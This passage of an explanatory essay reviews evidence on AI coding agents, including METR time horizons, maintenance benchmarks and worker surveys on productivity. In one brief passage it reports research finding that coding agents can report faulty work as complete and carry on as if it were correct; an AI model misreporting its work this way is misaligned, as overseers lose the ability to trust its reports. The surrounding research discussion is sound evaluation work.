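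As the compiler grew, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but still could not get the agents to fix several remaining problems. By then the compiler was about as large as hypothesis, the smaller of the two projects in METR's review. The agents had started with an empty folder, but they ended up with some of the usual difficulties of maintaining a large codebase.

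The project is strong evidence that agents can build a large program when they have a precise target and a good way to check their work. It is weaker evidence that starting without old code made the difference, because the compiler came with decades of tests and a working program to copy, which few new projects have. Someone who asks an agent for an application that customers will like can offer neither. The compiler also had no maintainer who could refuse a change for being hard to read.

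### Both kinds of work in one sample

A Stanford research group led by Yegor Denisov-Blanch compared new and existing projects directly. It collects the code histories of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies and scores each change with a model trained to imitate a panel of human experts. The scoring counts rewriting very recent code as waste, so a team gains nothing by writing bugs and then fixing them. AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), an account of a conference talk, gives estimates based on 136 teams at 27 companies.

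| Productivity gain from AI | New projects | Existing code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% | 0–10% |

At the midpoint of each range, the gain is about 18 points larger for new projects than for existing code on simple tasks, and 8 points larger on complex ones. Complexity makes a somewhat bigger difference. From simple to complex tasks, the gain falls by 23 points on new projects and 13 on existing code.

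These figures can replace the invented ones in the opening example, where the prototype builder spent 80% of the time on new projects and the maintainer 10%. If both had only simple tasks, the gains they saw would differ by about 12 points. If the builder had only simple tasks and the maintainer only complex ones, the builder would see a gain of about 32% and the maintainer about 6%. Most of that larger gap would come from task difficulty rather than the age of their code.

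The estimates are rough. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, calls them "orientative guidelines", and the slides give two different ranges for simple work on new projects, 30–35% and 35–40%. The data end in early 2025. Nobody assigned teams to projects at random, so those working on new projects may differ in other ways, such as skill or programming language. Results also vary widely between teams, with some as low as −20%, so METR's 19% slowdown on mature projects does not contradict a small average gain.

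*Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (Adnan, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) compared new and existing projects using more similar tasks. A microservice is a small program that handles one function of a larger system, such as payments. The researchers removed microservices from four systems and had three coding agents write them again. The agents worked either in the existing system, where they could study the remaining code and its connections to the missing part, or from written requirements alone, as on a new project. Their code passed 50–76% of its tests in the existing system and 81–98% when they worked from requirements alone.

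Some or all of the gap between new and existing projects could come from differences in the tests. Adnan and colleagues used unit tests for the existing systems, which check the internal parts of a program and may require those parts to have particular names. For the new services they used integration tests, which check whether a service works correctly with others. A service that did its job but had a different internal structure could fail the unit tests and pass the integration tests.

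The work can also be divided by stage. *Writing vs shipping code* uses data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure AI's effect at each step from writing code to releasing it. According to MIT Sloan, the tools work well in the early stages, but people still have to handle some of the technical tasks that hold up a release. Someone building a prototype may never reach those later stages, where a maintainer does much of the work.

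### When agents maintain their own code

Most coding benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote and grade a single change. In real maintenance, each change becomes part of the code that the next one builds on. *SWE-CI* (2026) calls the usual design "snapshot-based" and proposes following a codebase as it evolves. Several other benchmarks from 2026 do something similar, and in all of them agents did worse when they had to build on their own work.

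*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 projects whose requirements changed over a total of 227 rounds. Most agents' success rates were 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds that started from correct code than in continuous runs, which ended at the first failure. By round five, the overall pass rate had fallen to less than half its starting level. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% over 98 linked milestones.

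Drops like these don't prove that agents write code that is hard to maintain. If a run ends at its first failure, an agent with a constant 84% chance of passing each round will pass round five in only about 42% of runs, half its first-round rate. Later rounds may also be harder regardless of the quality of the earlier code.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from the agent's own, with everything else kept the same. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also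 required passing all the tests for earlier changes.

Almost all of the harm came from bugs already in the inherited code. Two-thirds of the starting points written by agents failed earlier tests, and agents that started from one of these almost never ended with every test passing. Where the inherited code passed all its tests but did not already solve the next task, agents did no worse with their own code than with human code (an estimated 2.7 points better, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should make sure all earlier tests still pass before they treat a change as finished, which was the purpose of Carlini's automatic checks.

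Agents may need help with this. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites evidence that they can report faulty work as complete and then continue as if it were correct.

The result may not hold for people who maintain large systems, such as payroll software. Pan and colleagues used projects with a median of 1,744 lines of code, compared with an average of 1.1 million in METR's trial, and three changes may be too few for untidy code to become a burden. Only agents did the later work on the code, and complexity that doesn't slow an agent down could still slow a human reader. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents consistently made projects more complex and increased the number of code-quality warnings.

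### Is the gap closing?

These differences may be temporary, as there is good evidence that AI is getting better at meeting maintainers' standards. Lu and colleagues report that the best score on the 100 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode was 34.3% in June 2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1% on version 2.0, which Cognition had made harder. In METR's review, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where tests miss faults. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which are large changes to existing systems rather than prototypes. However, Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no count of failures.

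It is less clear whether maintainers' acceptance is catching up with test scores. METR estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. With only the models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The answer also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as the share of passing patches that maintainers accept. If test scores rose from 40% to 80% while acceptance rose from 20% to 50%, the gap would grow from 20 points to 30, but maintainers would accept a larger share of the patches that pass.

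METR points out that maintainers' standards could also change once AI writes and reviews more of their projects' code. If agents become the main readers of a codebase, some of today's style rules may matter less, and maintainers could accept patches they now refuse, even if the models don't improve.

The evidence on new projects and existing code is older. Denisov-Blanch's figures stop in early 2025, and the newest model in the microservice experiment was GPT-5, from August 2025. Progress on FrontierCode shows that models have improved on existing code, but not whether they have improved even faster on new projects.

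## What a test suite leaves out: METR's time horizons

Programmers rarely have a list of the tasks that shaped their opinion of an AI model. The designers of a test suite do, and they also give the models tools and define success in advance, so other people can examine how these choices affected the result. METR's time horizons are a good example because many people cite them as a measure of AI progress in general. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

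### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours.

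METR first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks that nobody had attempted, METR's researchers estimated the time. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

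probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

In an invented example, a model has a horizon of one hour on a tidy suite, with β at 0.9. On a messier suite, each task is as hard for the model as a tidy task that is four times as long.

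| Human time | Success on the tidy suite | Success on the messier suite |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 8% |

The same model has a horizon of one hour on the first suite and 15 minutes on the second. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. On the tidy suite, this model reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

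If the messier suite cut every model's horizon to a quarter, the trend line would drop but its slope would stay the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite with easier ones raises all the horizons together. In their data, horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

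### Tasks that a program can score

Programs scored all 170 tasks. This made the grading consistent and let METR run thousands of attempts, but it ruled out work whose quality only a person can judge, such as a change that must be good enough to merge into a project. The tasks also had to be self-contained, so that someone who had never seen them could start work from the instructions. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people, limited resources or a need for high reliability.

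To find out how much such differences mattered, METR rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel and whether its environment changed during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In a sample of failed attempts, models seemed to struggle where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. But performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

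Models released up to early 2025 therefore had shorter time horizons on messier tasks, but those horizons did not grow visibly more slowly. Even the messiest of these tasks were still far tidier than the payroll maintainer's work, because a program could score them.

### Whose time sets the scale

The people METR timed had the right skills but did not know the project they were working on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity mattered, using a small set of coding tasks from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

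At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor an hour takes a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. A maintainer who reads "one-hour horizon" as an hour of their own work will find the model disappointing, while a newcomer to the project may find the figure about right. This fits evidence from METR's randomised trial that AI helped developers least on the work they knew best. Contractor time is still the right scale for a manager who would otherwise hire a contractor.

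Errors in human completion times can also distort the measured growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. The estimated human times for SWE-bench Verified were too low, especially for the easiest tasks. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so later models seemed to have improved more than they did.

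ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because it increased the estimated task lengths. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded.

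ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had more skilled people do the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so METR's estimates of the latest models' horizons would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than its chart shows.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test suite can't measure a model that solves nearly every task in it. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, and the best models could already complete many of them, so METR was building longer tasks.

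In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the suite contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take people instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR and had forecast slower growth in time horizons, adds that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

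By June, METR could no longer use its hardest tasks to set an upper limit on a new model's ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of these tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. However, it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic told it and background information on earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning. An outside evaluator without enough hard tasks has to rely more on the developer's evidence, as METR also did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic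 in October 2026* (2026).

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the rate in the 2025 paper. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

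Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

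One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to appear. If this is the reason, the tasks that can be scored automatically are both the ones that enter the suite and the ones models practice most, so progress on the suite will tend to overstate progress on other work.

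The people who graded the AI-designed evaluations build evaluations themselves, so they can see flaws in designs that might impress an outsider. But experts can also be strict with one another, as the maintainers in METR's SWE-bench review were with human-written patches. The result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals the same graders would have called useful if they hadn't known who wrote them.

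As in METR's earlier review of AI-written code, a yes-or-no verdict can also hide work that is close to usable. The designs could improve greatly from one model to the next without any being good enough to use.

METR made a similar distinction between kinds of task when it tested Anthropic's latest model before release. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but METR was uncertain about this.

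### Are the tasks too tidy?

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) says that the tasks behind METR's chart cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could take over. It therefore disputes some people's reading of the chart as a sign that machines will soon do most skilled work.

Critics also doubt that the tasks represent programming. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the main result, because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do. But a success rate depends on how long the tasks are as well as how messy they are, so the 30% figure, like a one-hour horizon, is not a fixed fact about the models. The figure also comes from models now well over a year old. A chart of the messier half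 would have started lower but, on the evidence Kwa and colleagues had, risen at a similar pace.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a model that meets the 50% standard on 16-hour tasks fails at them as often as it succeeds. This matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of between 4.5 and 7 hours. But the professionals METR timed failed on almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so the 50% standard is less lenient than it sounds.

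*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their internal work. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the estimate is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

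Part of this gap comes from extrapolation. Naam's time horizons were converted from the ECI, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The resulting 26.7 hours at 80% success is about what METR measured for public models at 50%. But even the 4.5 to 7 hours calculated above would be more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Familiarity with the code could explain much of the rest of the gap. If OpenAI's figure uses the time its own researchers would need, the ratio between contractors and maintainers applies, and a 25-fold gap shrinks to between fivefold and less than twofold. Messier work and stricter standards could account for what remains, in which case METR's chart and the internal data could both accurately describe the same models.

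Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which would be harder to reconcile with the chart than a constant gap. A constant 33-fold gap would mean that internal work was about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the current rate. If the slower growth continues, the suite overstates how fast models are improving at such work as well as how good they are at it. But four months is a short period, and task selection may have affected the internal data. If researchers gave the models harder jobs as the models improved, success rates would have risen more slowly than ability.

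### Are the steps equal?

The chart makes each doubling of the time horizon look like an equal amount of progress. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

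An AI model's time horizon could thus double three times in the flat region with only a small improvement in the model. Today's best models are well above that region, in a range where equal multiples of human time seem to be roughly equal steps in difficulty, but tasks that long have been the scarcest. The difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian use also depends on a statistical model, and a different one could stretch or compress it, since no scale of capability has natural units the way length does.

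People can use time horizons even if some doublings take a larger gain in ability than others. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over, for example, needs to know how long a job the model can do. The differences between doublings matter more to someone who argues that the next four will come quickly because the last four did.

### Does one general ability underlie the scores?

The choice of tasks would matter less if models had one general ability that showed up in every kind of work. The suite could then still show which of two models was more capable, even if the time horizons it produced were too long or too short.

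There is some evidence that METR's time horizons measure something real. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets us compare very different tasks, and that such a clear trend suggests the same. Defenders also point out that other domains show similar trends and that models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on others.

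These correlations are weaker evidence of a single ability than they appear. Some of the 0.73 correlation must come from task length, since nearly every model can do a three-second task and few could do an eight-hour one. Correlations between benchmarks have a similar weakness when the models were released years apart. Newer models are trained better and with more computing power, so they could improve at both coding and reading X-rays even if the two skills had nothing else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better test.

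The evidence from other domains is also less direct than METR's software results. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that METR estimated human times for some other benchmarks using assumptions specific to each one, and warns that such assumptions become less reliable as tasks become more varied and open-ended. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons can differ by a large factor between domains, which could be true even if they grow at similar rates. Tasks that take people longer are also not always harder for AI systems, which fail some spatial puzzles that people find easy and can quickly do some tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

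A general ability could therefore explain why different suites often rank models in the same order, but we couldn't use it to predict how well any of those models would do on a given job. For example, the four models compared earlier kept their order on the harder version of FrontierCode, even though two of them lost far more points than the others.

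## What workers report, and how AI changes the work they choose

A survey can cover work that no test suite includes, such as planning, meetings and repairs to old code, because respondents can judge AI's effect on everything they do. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

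### Whom METR asked, and what

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for seven months. METR found them through its staff's professional contacts, GitHub, X, and university and conference directories, and paid about 70% of them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People with strong views on AI or unusual ways of using it may have been more willing to reply, so the medians may not hold for technical workers in general.

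METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The first value question was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the answers to the two questions implied noticeably different gains. The median gain ranged from 40% to 100% across the three value questions, so the wording alone could make it two and a half times as large.

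METR discarded 10 of the 359 responses because they contained too many contradictions or impossible answers. The rest were fairly consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong, as the developers' were in METR's 2025 trial. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive much of the benefit.

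### Speed gain and value gain

The speed gain is the time AI saves on the tasks people do, and the value gain is the increase in the total value of the work they produce. The two differ because people change what they do when some tasks take less time.

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week on tasks that AI doesn't speed up. One week, the analyst also has a model build a dashboard, which takes half an hour. The dashboard would have taken a full week to build by hand, but it is worth only as much as an hour of the analyst's usual work.

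| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a usual week's tasks | 40 hours | 40 hours | none |
| Time for this week's tasks, with the dashboard | 79.5 hours | 40 hours | 2x |
| Value of a week's work, in hours of usual work | 40 | 40.5 | 1% |

The analyst could truthfully report doing this week's tasks twice as fast with AI. But AI did not save the analyst 39.5 hours of work, because nobody would have spent a week on something worth an hour.

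METR (2026) explains that the value gain from AI normally lies between the speed gain on the tasks people did before AI and the speed gain on the tasks they do now. This holds under some simplifying assumptions, including that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce as much value as possible. In one example, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, so the engineer's daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each. AI makes the old day's tasks 1.67 times as fast and the new day's tasks three times as fast. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by a factor of 2.24.

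The survey's medians have a similar gap, so a moderate change in people's tasks would be enough to explain it. METR had expected a wider gap. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, that alone makes the week's tasks 3.9 times as fast. The gap may be narrow because some people thought about speed when METR asked about value. In that case, even the 1.4x to 2x would be too high.

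METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that these tasks can make the speed gain exceed the value gain by any factor. One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but the researcher had hardly built any before, which suggests that they weren't worth much.

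However, people's past choices set only an upper limit on what such work is worth. If the analyst never built dashboards by hand, a dashboard must be worth less than 40 hours of usual work. If the analyst builds one now, it is probably worth at least half an hour. The week's value gain could therefore be anywhere from nothing to almost 100%, and only judging the dashboard's worth directly can narrow the range.

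Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the value gains at Anthropic are still large, though this is a personal view that some colleagues reject. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model gives a gain in research output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. Kwa lowers this to a central estimate of 2.5x to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

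Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI-written code is also 1.8 times as wordy as human code, the estimate falls to about 2x. The calculation assumes that researchers choose their tasks to make the most progress, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

Estimates based on the old task mix can also be wrong once the mix changes. A common shortcut estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying a task's share of working time by the speed gain on it. Cunningham (2025) notes that, with shares from before AI, this estimate is too low when people can switch to the faster task and too high when the tasks have to be done together. Suppose a programmer spends half the day writing code and half reviewing it, and AI makes the writing four times as fast. The shortcut gives a gain of 0.5 × 3,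 or 150%. But if code that took an hour to write still needs an hour of review, the total falls from two hours to 1.25, a gain of only 60%.

### How much of the work is new

Anthropic's staff describe the same change in their work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents said they were 50% more productive with Claude and used it in 59% of their work. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, which implies that about 16% of all their work was new.

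Some of the new work was optional, such as interactive dashboards, but staff also mentioned tests, documentation and repairs to badly structured code. A maintainer might consider those repairs overdue, so not everything that AI makes practical should count as a Cadillac task.

In interviews, staff said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or boring. They kept most design decisions for themselves, along with tasks that depended on knowledge Claude lacked. Anthropic points out that the tasks they kept resemble the conditions under which METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown, and suggests that its staff may have gained more because they chose tasks well. That is plausible, but choosing tasks this way also means they mostly saw Claude do work that suited it. They were also judging their employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous.

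When people choose more of the tasks that suit AI, the model can also seem to improve when it hasn't. If the maintainer in the opening example starts building small tools, and new projects rise from 10% to 40% of the work, the model's success rate rises from 45% to 60%. The maintainer might attribute the 15-point rise to a better model, although only the tasks have changed. METR (2026) reports that some developers in its second trial said coding agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted.

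METR estimated time savings from transcripts instead of asking people to recall them. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each transcript, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

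METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the staff's productivity gains. One person reviewed eight of their own code changes and said they wouldn't have done the equivalent of three and a half of them without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall.

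The model's time estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison. The seven people also differed in how many agents they ran, as well as in their tasks. The person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

### Who reports the largest gains

METR's comparisons between groups of survey respondents bear most directly on whether people's tasks shape their opinions of AI. Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger value gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains.

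Startup workers probably do more new-project work, where the Stanford data showed larger gains from AI. They may also have lower standards for finished code and more freedom to choose their tools, and startups may attract people who already like AI. AI may help the heavier users more because they have learned to use it well, or they may use it more because their tasks suit it.

METR offers four possible explanations for its staff's low answers:

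- They know that people in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect, and have corrected their own estimates towards the truth.
- They give that trial too much weight, and their estimates are now too low.
- They have a different mix of tasks from the other respondents.
- They are less free to switch to tasks where AI would add a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. All four explanations predict lower answers, so the answers alone aren't enough to tell which is right. To tell whether the staff are well calibrated or too cautious, METR would need to know how much more value they actually produce with AI. To test the explanations based on tasks, it would need to know what the staff work on and what they would have done without AI.

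The survey asked people how they divided their time between activities, so METR could compare its staff with outsiders who divide theirs similarly. But two programmers who each report spending half their time on coding could be doing very different work. METR describes a similar problem with an estimate that Claude raises productivity by 17% across the economy. The estimate applied a fivefold speed gain to whole categories of work, such as translating documents. But people may spend as much time on translation as before and choose more of the translations that Claude does well.

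The low response rate suggests a fifth explanation. METR's staff and their contacts were much more likely to answer than the people METR emailed. If enthusiasts were the outsiders most likely to reply, METR's staff would look cautious by comparison even if their views were typical of technical workers.

The transcripts don't settle the matter. When several METR staff estimated their own time savings over a few days, their figures were all lower than the model's. The staff may have been too cautious, or the model's estimates too high. The human estimates that METR used to check the model also came from its staff, so they could be too cautious as well.

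METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold value gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It had doubts about two more, because what they described didn't match its impression of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought speed or quantity described the improvement better than value. It had too little information about the last two. These seven are the most extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about whether a typical answer of 2x is too high. Public results also miss some valuable work.

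Surveys also disagree about the direction of change. METR's respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. But in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The two surveys asked different people different questions. People could also get more value from AI while feeling that it saves them less time, if they fill the hours it frees with new work.

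### Asking better questions

AI companies also survey their staff when they assess whether a model is dangerously capable, although METR (2026) found that one such survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR mainly advises these companies to ask about value instead of speed. If they do ask how much faster people work, they should at least specify whether they mean the tasks people would have done without AI or the tasks people do now.

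The choice of tasks can matter a great deal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Most of the METR team that assessed the company thought its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the results, and many of the extra experiments may not have been worth running before.

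METR also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of work more objectively than those who do it. But managers also see a skewed sample. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Leaders may know more about what happens to AI-written code after someone submits it, but less about failed attempts that developers never submitted.

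METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly so that it could compare their predictions for 2027 with what they report that year. This would expose some inconsistencies, but it wouldn't detect people who overestimate AI's effect by the same amount every year.

### Karpathy's two groups

Some people in the industry have noticed that people's opinions of AI vary with how they use it. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who previously worked at OpenAI and led AI work at Tesla, described two groups who were "speaking past each other". One group had tried free or outdated versions of ChatGPT and laughed at their mistakes. The other paid for the best coding agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, where recent progress had been greatest.

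The two groups were partly judging different models. Willison (2026) points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the paid products, which many people would not guess. Someone who found voice mode unreliable may have been right about it, and wrong only in assuming that the best models were no better. Trying more varied tasks with the same model would not have corrected that mistake.

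Karpathy's point about the type of work is closer to task-mix skew, but his groups differ in both model and work, so we can't tell from their disagreement how much each matters. It would be better to compare people who pay for the same model but use it for different things, such as programming and writing letters. Even then, people who already think highly of AI are more likely to pay for it and to give it difficult work. Karpathy himself belongs to the second group. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that he spends 16 hours a day instructing groups of agents.

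### The missing experiment

The direct test would randomly assign people to different kinds of task with the same model, then ask how capable they think it is. None of the studies described so far did this, and it may be that no published experiment has. METR's pilot on speeding up a script varied the model instead of the task, and Biswas and colleagues used a simulated AI.

In a fairly simple version of such an experiment, researchers could recruit programmers with similar experience and give them all the same coding agent for a day. They would randomly assign half to build new applications and half to fix problems in a large, old codebase. Everyone would then predict how often the agent would succeed on a third set of tasks. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups' average predictions beyond chance would come from the work they had done. The researchers would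 have already run the agent on the third set many times, so they could compare each group's predictions with its real success rate.

The experiment might not need many people. If individual predictions typically vary by 20 percentage points around the average, researchers would need about 28 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the groups. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 250 per group.

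Researchers should also ask a vaguer question, such as how good the agent is at programming in general. If the groups disagreed about that but made the same predictions for the third set of tasks, they would mostly be using "programming" to mean different things. If their predictions differed too, their own tasks would have distorted their expectations of work they had not tried. A third group that chose its own tasks could show how much people add to the distortion by giving the agent work they expect it to do well.

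The effect could be smaller than in ordinary life, because participants would work for only a day, while a real maintainer spends years on one system. Participants would also know that someone else had chosen their tasks, which might make them more careful about generalising than people doing their own jobs.

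## How Anthropic used staff judgment in its risk reports

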